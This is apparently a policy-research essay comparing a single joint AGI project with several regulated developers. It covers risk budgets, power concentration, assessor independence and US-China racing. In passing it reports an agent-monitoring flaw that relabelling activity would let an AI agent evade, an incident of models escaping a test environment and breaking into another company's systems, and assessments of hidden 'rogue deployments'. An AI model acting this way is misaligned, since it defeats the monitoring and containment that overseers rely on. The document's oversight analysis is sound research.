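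If nonplus is roughly right, the number of companies matters less than their relationship with the state. A president needs the cooperation of only one leading company, so having three doesn't remove the danger. But the other two could still give auditors, legislators and the army comparable AI, and a company can refuse a government's request, which a government department usually can't. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot. A national project would put both sides under the same leadership, which would largely remove that kind of dispute and would also remove the main obstacle nonplus sees for a company leader.

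A project run by several states might avoid this problem. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them, because each member fears the others and will demand checks on them. Leaders of democracies also seldom want to be dictators, so it would be very unusual for most of a coalition's leaders to want this at once.

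Suppose one democratic leader in ten would take dictatorial power if given the chance. A project with a single leader would then have a 10% chance of being led by a would-be dictator. If five leaders shared control equally and any three could decide, the chance that at least three were would-be dictators would be 0.9%, assuming their ambitions were independent. Sharing control helps less when one member dominates. MacAskill's design would give the United States 52% of the votes, so the other members could restrain it only on the major decisions that need wider consent.

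Better internal rules could also help. A single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and its charter could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less dependable than competition, because a company has to serve its customers to survive, whereas a project's leaders could change the policy. They hadn't seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its restrictions. Restoring competition later would also be difficult. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that a national project might buy up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the law allowed it.

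### Two verdicts from Forethought

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought conclude that centralising Western AGI development is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, though they stress their uncertainty. Their colleague MacAskill tentatively concludes that an international project is the most desirable feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence. The researchers compare different alternatives, so their conclusions do not directly conflict.

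Hadshar and Davidson compare several Western projects with a single Western project, which they expect to be closely tied to the US government. MacAskill compares a coalition of countries with three other arrangements.

| Alternative | In favour of an international project | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Limits the power of any one country; may have a larger lead over competitors | More bureaucracy; more participants to keep secure |
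| Private companies under regulation | Less racing and more time to manage risks; possibly better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| A global project led by the United Nations | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

The middle row is the closest to Hadshar and Davidson's question. On that comparison, MacAskill agrees with them that a single project would concentrate power more than regulated companies would, and he names this among his main hesitations. The claim that an international project reduces the danger of dictatorship comes from the first row, which compares it with a project that one government controls. Someone could consistently hold that a purely American project carries the most risk of a power seizure, a coalition less, and regulated companies the least.

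MacAskill sees more benefit in a monopoly than Hadshar and Davidson do. He thinks one could slow AI development at the crucial time, and that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could probably control racing between Western companies, in which case a merger would add less. They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledge that a higher chance might outweigh the danger of concentrated power, though they had not modelled that trade-off. A reader who accepted the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance if development goes at full speed might well reach the opposite conclusion from the same arguments.

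Neither verdict should carry much weight by itself. Hadshar and Davidson called their paper a rough research note, and MacAskill described his as work in progress on a subject he didn't plan to pursue. Most of the detailed work on this risk also comes from the same small institute, so its papers don't independently confirm one another. Hadshar and Davidson's most useful conclusion may be that good and bad versions of either structure differ more from each other than the two structures do. A joint project with real outside oversight could well be safer than several companies under a president who can command all of them.

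### Whether power-seizure risk belongs in the budget

A dictatorship that AI made permanent would be an irreversible catastrophe, even if the technology had worked exactly as its owners intended. But the AI Futures Project's 40% limit covers only takeover by AI, and assessors who study training runs would naturally look for accidents and loss of control. An assessment limited to those risks would credit a joint project for avoiding duplicated work but ignore the danger of concentrating power, making the project look safer than it is.

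The joint project in the duplication example could make ten advances, each with a cumulative hazard of 0.05, on a 40% risk budget, which equals a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that someone uses the project to seize power. That risk uses 0.105 of the budget, leaving enough for eight advances. If the budget were 1% instead, the power-seizure risk would be about ten times the budget before the project trained anything. Assessors would also have to count the power-seizure risk from separate developers, so the comparison depends on how much that risk differs between the two structures.

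The estimate by nonplus suggests that the risk of concentrated power could use up a large share of the budget. A 23% probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.26, about half of the 0.51 that corresponds to a 40% budget. The estimate assumes that people have solved the alignment problem, so it can be combined with the risk that they haven't. If the world had a 40% chance of losing control of AI and otherwise a 23% chance of falling under a few people's control, the total risk would be 54%. This is only an illustration, since nonplus's estimate covers the whole century and the AI Futures Project's covers a much shorter period. Nor does nonplus's estimate show how much of the 23% a joint project would add or remove.

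Some cases belong to both categories. For example, people might stage a coup with AI that seems loyal but has its own goals. According to the coup report, they could succeed for a while before the AI took power from them. Assessors should count that route only once. The risk of a power seizure also continues after development ends. A constant risk of 0.5% a month amounts to 8.6% over an 18-month budget period but 45% over ten years, so a project that kept its monopoly could stay within a short-term budget even if most of the risk came after the budget period.

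Any of these risks is very hard to quantify reliably. Gunitsky (2026) argues in *We're all going to die?* that existential threats involve uncertainty rather than measurable risk, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the odds. Percentages then express someone's confidence and can look more precise than they are. The same uncertainty applies to AI takeover, so it isn't a reason to include one danger and leave out the other.

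Estimating the risk that someone will seize power has some difficulties of its own. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities, but they have no comparable test for what a future president will want. Leaders can conceal their plans or form them only once they see an opportunity. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are a limited guide because they depended on human supporters, whom AI might make unnecessary. The event is also hard to define, because a few people might gain control gradually through elections, wealth and influence over information, with no single day on which democracy ended. The officials who approve the estimate may also belong to the government whose power is being assessed.

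Some people would therefore want a separate limit on the risk of dictatorship. With a single total, a project could offset a higher chance of dictatorship by improving its protection against accidents. Its leaders might gain from that exchange while everyone else bore the added risk. Anyone who shares the One Ring essay's view that domination is wrong in itself would reject the exchange even if it lowered the total. A single total could also let a very rough guess about politics swamp a better estimate of technical risk.

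But an absolute limit could rule out a joint project with a small power-seizure risk even if the alternative carried a much larger risk of human extinction. Forethought's coup report recommends avoiding centralisation "unless it’s necessary to reduce other risks", which allows a trade-off. People may also disagree about whether permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction, and a budget that adds their probabilities weights them equally.

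It is probably better to count power-seizure risk toward the common total and also set a lower ceiling on it. A project that reduced its power-seizure risk could then take more technical risk, but reducing technical risk wouldn't allow it to exceed the ceiling. Since nobody can calculate power-seizure risk with much confidence, the ceiling might have to consist of concrete prohibitions, much as COSPAR replaced its contamination limit with lists of precautions. Forethought's coup report proposes several, including that no one person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that no single actor should have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

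## Measuring and enforcing the budget on one project or several

A risk budget is harder for inspectors to check than a prohibition because it depends on a probability. Someone has to estimate how much risk each developer will run in the coming period, add up the estimates, compare the total with the budget, and act if the total is too high. The number of developers affects each of these steps.

### Estimating one developer's risk

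The AI Futures Project describes a procedure in which the government would choose several outside organisations as risk assessors, and every frontier company would have to give them the access an employee has. Each assessor would estimate the company's risk for a specific future period, because a review after an irreversible event would be useless. The regulator would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight at every company, and compare the result with the monthly cap.

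Suppose three assessors estimate a company's risk for next month at 0.4%, 1% and 2.5%, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The weighted average is 1%, so the company just meets a 1% cap. If the regulator swapped the first and last weights, the average would be about 1.6% and the company would fail, although no assessor had changed their estimate. Fixing the weights in advance stops a government from changing them to fail a company it dislikes.

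Employee-level access matters because many dangers are invisible from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from the company's coding tool, so an agent could escape it altogether by changing one software setting to relabel its activity. Nobody could have found this flaw by questioning the finished model. On-site assessors would also shorten the delay that makes hidden progress tempting in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

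This kind of access is new and still patchy. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the agreements weaker than the employee-level access that Altman had promised. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of the four will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. There will be limits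 on what they can see, but they will have the right to describe those limits publicly.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A regulator enforcing a monthly cap would need the results sooner. A company that ran a monthly risk of 2% instead of 1% for one quarter would use up an extra 0.03 of cumulative hazard, more than a sixth of its share in the three-company example.

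### Whether anyone can measure the risk

None of these assessors has yet produced the number that the procedure requires. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge, but couldn't make it hard to shut down. This finding is useful, but nobody can subtract it from a budget, and the AI Futures Project notes that METR gave no quantitative estimates.

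Ziosi and colleagues find the underlying science immature. Tests measure what a model can do, but there is little guidance on how to turn the results into a probability of harm. Like Gunitsky, they find no past cases of loss of control to estimate from, and they warn against false precision. There is also no established way to combine a model's risks into one judgement, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

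Assessors and developers can look at much the same evidence and disagree. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion, though METR did not say that the risk was high. A regulator would struggle to use either finding to decide whether a company is above or below 1% a month.

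*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) is the most detailed attempt to put companies on a common scale. It proposes a minimum threshold for every company and a shared way of measuring whether a model has crossed it. The companies' current thresholds aren't comparable. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, and Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds in February 2026. The same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Anterola and colleagues think this invites a race to the bottom, because a company with a weak threshold can claim to be as safe as one with a strict threshold.

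Their success varies with the danger:

- For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, and take the difference. They consider this workable but very uncertain. Even the current annual cost of cybercrime, which they put at about $500 billion, has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and most of their other inputs are illustrative guesses.
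- For biological weapons, they could not set a threshold. There have been practically no sophisticated modern attacks, so experts can offer probabilities but nobody can check them.
- For AI that automates AI research, they judged that modelling the routes to harm isn't currently feasible. They fall back on speed. The threshold is progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. By their calculation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview represented progress about 2.7 times faster than trend.

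The last of these is closest to the danger that a budget for AI takeover would cover, and it doesn't involve a probability. A company that crosses the threshold triggers a rule, but nobody knows how much hazard it has used. The test is also backward-looking, and a company could pass it by delaying a release. Harmonised thresholds would make developers easier to compare and could support a licensing system, but a regulator can't yet use them to work out how much of a 40% or 1% budget is left.

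### Who the assessors answer to

Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early audits that companies described as external, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Developers still have some of this control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from when they wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

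METR has been unusually open about these pressures. Companies in its four-company assessment could withdraw at any point without METR disclosing it. METR needs good relations with them, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and did not need for its main conclusions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to people at the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A law could fix the last problem by making access compulsory, but it would not fix the staffing shortage or the social ties.

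A joint project would make some of this easier. If four assessors each kept six people at each of three companies, they would need 72 evaluators. A single project the size of one of those companies would need 24, and a larger one might still need fewer than 72. Ziosi and colleagues observe that only a handful of organisations can do the work, so needing fewer evaluators is a real advantage for now.

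The assessors of a joint project would have no other frontier project to assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. It adds that auditors can limit their dependence by serving clients outside frontier AI. Those clients would provide income but no experience of frontier AI, so an assessor would still have a strong reason not to displease the director of the only frontier project.

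The assessors of a joint project would also have no other project to compare it with. Suppose assessors estimate a hazard of 1% a month at two companies with similar models and 0.3% at a third. Either the third company has found something worth copying or its assessors have missed something, and they can investigate which. With only one project, assessors could compare this month's estimate only with last month's, which they may have reached by the same mistaken method.

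### Adding the estimates together

For a joint project, the regulator would compare one estimate with the budget. With several developers, it also needs to know how much of their risk is common to them all. If three companies each have an estimated hazard of 0.05, of which 0.02 is common to all three, the true total is 0.11, but adding the estimates gives 0.15. A regulator that added them would stop the companies when they had used less than three quarters of the budget. One that assumed all the risk was common would count only 0.05 and let them use more than twice the budget.

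Only someone who has seen inside all three companies can estimate the common part, which is a reason to send the same assessors to each. The companies would worry about their secrets and might also object to being ranked. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, but a risk budget divided among several developers can't work without such comparisons.

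Each company would have reason to understate its own risk. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe, and says it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this pressure. It also says that a limit on near-term risk may do little to encourage research that pays off years later. A company could meet this month's cap by monitoring its models more closely while neglecting the alignment research it will need for later models. A joint project could do the same, but it would not be under pressure to match a rival's lower estimate.

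Trusted risk estimates could help separate developers coordinate, a benefit that a single joint project would not need. The AI Futures Project suggests that rivals who believed each other's figures could lower their risk step by step, each watching the others do the same, even without a government to compel them. It calls this arrangement very fragile because a single company could break it.

### What errors do to the total

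Suppose assessors are equally likely to report half of a developer's true hazard or one and a half times the true figure, and the developer stops when its reported hazard reaches its share of the budget. A developer whose hazard they underestimate will create twice its share before stopping, while one whose hazard they overestimate will create two thirds of its share. So even though the estimates are right on average, developers create an average of 1.33 times their share.

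The table applies this to a 40% budget. It compares a joint project with three developers that split the budget equally, have no risk in common and have independent errors in their estimates.

| True probability of catastrophe | How often with one joint project | How often with three developers |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 43% | never | 37.5% |
| 55% | never | 37.5% |
| 64% | 50% | 12.5% |
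| Average | 46% | 48% |

Three developers exceed the budget seven times out of eight, but usually by less than the joint project, which exceeds it half the time and reaches 64% whenever it does. Separate estimates therefore make the worst case less likely without lowering the average, but only if their errors are independent. That seems unlikely when a few organisations assess everyone by the same methods, which make estimates easier to compare but also more likely to be wrong together. If all three estimates were always wrong in the same direction, the developers would have the same odds as the joint project.

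A regulator could allow for estimation error by stopping developers early. In this example, it would have to stop the joint project at an estimated hazard of 0.41 instead of 0.51 to bring the average risk down to 40%. With three developers, the combined limit would have to be about 0.39. European guidance on general-purpose AI calls for safety margins of this kind, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave them out. The right margin depends on how large the estimation errors tend to be, which nobody knows for AI takeover.

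Splitting the budget among several developers has an advantage if assessors are good at ranking risks but bad at estimating their absolute levels. A regulator who can tell that one company is three times as dangerous as another can cut the more dangerous company's share or close it down, even if both risk estimates are far off. With a single project, the regulator has no other developer to compare it with and must rely on the absolute estimate.

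### Acting on an overrun

If one of several developers has a share of 0.17 and turns out to have used 0.22, it can't give the extra 0.05 back. The regulator has to cut the shares of rivals who kept to the rules, or let the total rise. Holding part of the budget in reserve would avoid that choice but leave every developer with a smaller share. If a joint project overran, the regulator would have only that project's future work to cut.

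The obvious penalty is suspension. A government will carry out the threat only if it thinks the danger removed is worth more than the progress lost. Write b for the benefit lost during a month's suspension, L for the loss from a catastrophe and h for the cumulative hazard that the suspension removes. The threat is believable when

h > b / L.

Suppose a month of frontier progress is worth 1 unit and the government puts the loss from a catastrophe at 100 units. It would suspend a sole project for a month only if that cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. If it suspended one of three similar companies instead, customers could switch to the other two, so the loss might be only 0.1 units. The government would then act to cut the probability by anything more than 0.1 percentage points. Leaders of a joint project who understood this could ignore warnings of risks between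 those two thresholds without expecting a suspension.

A government that took extinction seriously would set L so high that it would stop either structure at once. The difference between the structures matters when officials want the technology badly or don't trust the estimate. If they privately believe only a tenth of the risk that assessors report, they will stop the sole project only when the reported risk reaches 10%, but will stop one company of three at 1%. Poor measurement therefore weakens the threat to stop a joint project more than the threat to stop one of several developers.

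A joint project, however, would have less reason to resist a suspension if no outsider were close behind. In Gan's main scenario, a lab with two rivals loses about 2.75% of its value by arriving a month late, nearly all of it because its chance of winning the prize falls. A lab without rivals loses only 0.25%, from the wait itself. A suspended company would therefore have good reason to fight in court, lobby politicians and hide its next overrun. The director of a joint project could accept a month's pause and resume from the same place, without a competitor gaining from the delay. If fear of losing the race is the main obstacle to stopping, a sole project should be easier to halt.

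A joint project is probably easier to pause briefly and harder to stop for long. A short pause does it little harm, but after a few months its member governments would be going without progress they had paid for, and those same governments would decide whether to continue. Penalties short of a full stop would help. A regulator could forbid new training while leaving existing models in service, withdraw one dangerous model, or cut the project's computing power. It could also threaten to replace the director, which would do the world much less harm than a shutdown. None of this helps if the regulator reports to the people who run the project. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a related point about today's companies, that outside assessment may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions.

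### Making rivals pay for each other's disasters

Fines and lawsuits are a weak deterrent to catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, any further damage costs the company nothing, so it has no financial reason to prevent the excess.

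Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier company caused a disaster and couldn't cover the damages, the other frontier companies would have to pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each one is. The proposal is based on the state funds through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor. A formula could approximate riskiness from factors like computing power and AI revenue, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits calculates what each bank owes.

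Say a company causes $3 trillion of damage and can pay only $1 trillion. If the formula rates one of its two rivals as three times as risky as the other, the riskier rival owes $1.5 trillion of the remaining $2 trillion and the other owes $0.5 trillion. A 1% annual chance of such a disaster costs the riskier rival $15 billion a year on average, so it would be worth that rival spending billions to make the company safer. Friedman expects companies to respond by monitoring one another, sharing alignment tools or forming mutual insurance schemes, as large American law firms have done. Engineers at a rival company may also know better than any official where to look for problems.

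Friedman acknowledges that the scheme couldn't eliminate catastrophic risk by itself. It seems best suited to disasters that courts and companies would survive, such as a large cyberattack, since nobody would collect after an AI takeover. A formula based only on size would charge a large careful company more than a small careless one and reward neither for better precautions. Including some measure of safety could fix this, but would bring back the problem of measurement. Rivals who watched one another closely might also find it easier to fix prices.

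A joint project has no rivals to bill for its damages, but its member states could promise to cover them jointly, which would give each state a reason to watch how the others ran the project. But governments would pay with taxpayers' money, and officials would probably feel the threat less keenly than shareholders would.

### Assessments as a political weapon

A regulator who can close a company based on an estimated probability has a lot of discretion. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious weakness of its own proposal. If an assessor rates a company as too dangerous because the president dislikes its founder, or goes easy on a friend, nobody can prove that the judgement was biased.

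The group suggests limits on computing power as a less subjective alternative to risk assessment. Companies might have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research. Auditors can count chips, every company faces the same percentages, and others can later find a secret training run that a bribed official overlooked. But fixed percentages slow development most when models are still relatively weak, and they don't reward a company for choosing a safer design. The group still prefers risk assessment if a government can do it well.

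The choice of assessors is already political. In September 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long supported AI safety work. A government could use such complaints, even fair ones, to remove an unwelcome assessor. Giving assessors equal weight would not prevent this, because the weights apply only to those who remain on the list.

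With several developers, the main danger is that a government singles one out for an unfairly high risk rating. With a joint project, the pressure would mostly be to understate risk, because a high estimate would embarrass the governments that own the project. That may be the worse problem, since nobody inside a joint project has much reason to complain that its rating is too low, while a company rated unfairly high will complain loudly and can point to its rivals' ratings.

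## What happens when a major state stays outside the joint project

A joint project avoids repeating the risk of each advance only if nobody outside it makes the same advance. If the United States and its allies formed a project without China, Chinese developers would keep training their own models, and China would not have agreed to stay within the risk budget. A project without the United States would achieve even less, because the leading companies are American and the project would add one more developer instead of replacing them.

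### Two frontiers and one budget

Suppose three American companies merge, and half of the step hazard of each advance is common to all developers. The table shows how much hazard the merger removes if Chinese developers make the same advances at the same risk.

| Chinese developers outside the project | Duplication factor before the merger | Duplication factor after it | Hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|
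| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 29% |

The merger removes the same amount of hazard in every row, so it is still worth having if China stays out and doesn't react, though it then removes a smaller share of the total hazard.

Keeping to the budget is harder when a major state stays outside the joint project. In the AI Futures Project's example, three American companies use up the entire 40% risk budget, which leaves nothing for China. If a Western project ran a 40% risk and a separate Chinese project ran a 30% risk, the total would be 58%. The Western project would have to cut its risk to 14% to bring the total down to 40%. If the Chinese project's risk were above 40%, the West couldn't keep the world within the budget even by stopping all its development.

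The AI Futures Project acknowledges that American rules don't control countries that are behind in AI, which makes it hard to know what level of risk is a realistic target. It suggests that the United States could tighten its risk limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. That might help the United States stay ahead, but a global budget is a fixed total, so if China used more of it, the United States and other countries would have to use less.

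### How China might respond to a Western merger

Forethought expects a country with a longer lead to feel less pressure to race. Pooling the West's computing power could therefore reduce racing. It could speed up Western development and lengthen the West's lead, giving the project time to pause later, when its models became dangerous.

Gan's formula for research speed gives a rough estimate of the time a merger could gain. Speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for research, and the supply of computing power doubles every six months. If three equal companies would each take 18 months to reach the final capability alone, a merged project would take about 12.5 months, saving about 5.5. A Chinese developer seven months behind the original schedule would then be about 12.5 months behind the merged project.

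But China might merge its own developers in response. If it gained as much speed as the West did, the lead would shrink back to seven months, and both sides would arrive 5.5 months earlier than if neither had merged. Forethought thinks China might centralise faster and more efficiently than the West, leaving the West with a shorter lead than it started with. China might also try harder to steal the project's models, or blockade Taiwan to slow the project.

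Some obstacles would be domestic. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could cancel part of the gain from pooled computing power. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause, however long its lead. The difficulty of pausing seems the weakest point in the case for a Western merger, since a longer lead makes development safer only if someone uses it to slow down.

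Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify racing between the United States and China without making an American win much more likely. Forethought doesn't estimate how large these effects would be, so the guess depends on a judgement about how Chinese leaders would react.

China's dependence on American work might limit its response. Because of this dependence, the AI Futures Project expects that China would need about a year to close a lead of four to eight months if American development stopped. The group adds that the United States could even lengthen its lead by slowing down while rapidly improving security, since a country that races ahead with poor security may have its best model stolen soon after finishing it. A joint project could follow this strategy, but so could separate companies under a common rule.

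### A rival as a deadline

A rival outside the project limits how long the project can spend on safety. In a study of risk ceilings, Gan models this limit as a deadline. A regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months compared with full-speed development. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so the leading lab has at most 30 months.

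Gan works out whether the lab can learn enough about safety in that time:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so safety knowledge has to reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57.
2. That takes about 5.8 halvings. If the lab devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months.
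3. This assumes the productivity that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. If research is only a times as productive, the lab needs 17.2/a months.
4. The lab can meet the deadline only if 17.2/a is no more than 30, so a must be at least 0.57.

If the productivity of safety research might be below 57% of the fitted value Gan assumed, no rule can guarantee both promises. In practice, productivity must be higher than 57%, because the lab also has to develop the model. Gan's plan, a year of safety research before normal development, works if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value and the lab puts all its spare computing power into safety. Once development starts, that spare power is seven eighths of the total. At exactly 69%, the plan's risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

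The figure is low mainly because Gan's plan keeps the hazard below the ceiling until the very end. A lab that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77% risk.

With the same ceiling, Gan's formula also shows the value of a longer deadline.

| Delay the rival allows | Longest possible development | Minimum productivity, relative to the fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 0.95 |
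| 6 months | 24 months | 0.72 |
| 12 months | 30 months | 0.57 |
| 2 years | 42 months | 0.41 |
| 5 years | 78 months | 0.22 |

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years, perhaps decades. The extra time may be the best reason to include China, because nobody knows how productive safety research is. With a five-year delay, the promises might hold even if research were less than a quarter as productive as Gan assumed.

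Gan's results also count against hurrying now in order to use a lead for a pause near the end. In the main scenario, a month's pause at the start removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Later pauses remove less, and after month 15.9 a pause increases the hazard, because keeping the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains that could be made safer by what the lab learns. The AI Futures Project, however, would rather slow down late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan finds that waiting can be better if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what the lab learns early stops being useful. The best time for a year-long pause is then month 9.2, but this leaves a 27% risk, only slightly below the 30% from pausing at the start.

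The rival in this model only sets the deadline, and the total leaves out the risk from the rival's own AI. If the leading lab finished with an 8% risk and the rival then followed at full speed with a 75% risk, the world's total risk would be 77%. Gan assumes that the danger ends when the leading lab finishes, for example because its AI can help make later systems safe. A Western project's AI would therefore have to make Chinese systems safe too, or protect the world from them, for the world's total risk to be 8%.

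### Whether states have to race

A deadline matters only if the rival keeps going and would gain a great deal by getting ahead. *Against racing to AGI* argues that governments shouldn't take either for granted. It sets out four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else.
- A country's security therefore depends on who gets it first.
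- Some other country is racing or probably will.

On these assumptions, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In the paper's illustration, each country gets 3 units if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

The paper's main objection is that this leaves out the danger of racing, which threatens the winner too. Suppose each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5 units, because racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. The table shows one country's payoff before and after these reductions.

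| One country's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, still 3 | 0, becomes −1.5 |
| Race | 4, becomes 2.5 | 2, becomes −1 |

A country now does better by matching what the other does, whether that is holding back or racing. With these numbers, it should hold back as long as it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to race. The numbers are only illustrative, but the choice depends heavily on what each side expects. According to the paper, racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race, but such certainty is implausible, and cooperation and perhaps careful deterrence can change what the opponent does.

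It also doubts that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. If that country couldn't, finishing second would be less disastrous, and a project could accept a longer delay than Gan's deadline allows.

A Western merger could make China more likely to race, especially if Western leaders presented it as a way to win. It could also increase the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a country has a reason to attack first if it expects a rival to gain control over it through AGI, particularly when the rival can't credibly promise not to use AGI that way. A budget that counts only AI takeover would leave out this risk of war.

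A government deciding whether to form a project without China therefore shouldn't treat China's pace of AI development as fixed, though none of this shows that China would hold back if the West did.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026. After the first, in Washington in September, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI. CBS News'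 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

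At the second summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They still agreed to establish some "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

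None of these reported commitments involves joint development, a limit on speed or a shared limit on risk. The agreement on military decisions concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could honour it while racing to build stronger models.

The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could still reduce risk somewhat. If a developer in one country found that its model had tried to escape, a prompt warning could help developers in the other avoid the same failure, which would lower the duplication factor without a merger. Shared testing methods could also make the two countries' risk estimates easier to compare, which would be necessary for any later agreement on a budget. But a government might hesitate to report an incident that revealed how advanced its models were, and neither country has promised to stop development after a warning.

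### Which states need to be members

A joint project needs as members only the countries that could otherwise reach dangerous levels of capability during the budget period, whether by their own research, by copying or by theft. At present that means at least the United States and China. Most other countries could stay out without adding another frontier developer, as long as they didn't host unmonitored data centres where someone else could train a frontier model.

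Members of the joint project could manage without a rival state for a while if they kept it far enough behind. Bessent thinks China's effort to replace American chips is probably many years behind. If so, export controls might prevent Chinese developers from reaching the most dangerous levels before the budget period ended. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average, despite earlier controls.

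A short budget period could also make a project without China look safer than it is. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes after month 15. A rival on the same path but seven months behind would reach that stage in month 22, so an 18-month budget would leave out most of its risk. The budget period has to run until rivals have also passed the dangerous levels, or until the project can protect the world from their systems.

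China could also remain separate and accept a share of the budget, with inspections to check that it stayed within that share. Some work would still be duplicated, but both countries would draw on the same total. A coalition of democracies, as in MacAskill's proposal, would have to win China's agreement through inducements or pressure. Without that agreement, its members could limit only their own risk, and they would have to guess China's risk and subtract it from the global budget before deciding how much they could use.

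## A calculation of which structure gets more from the same total

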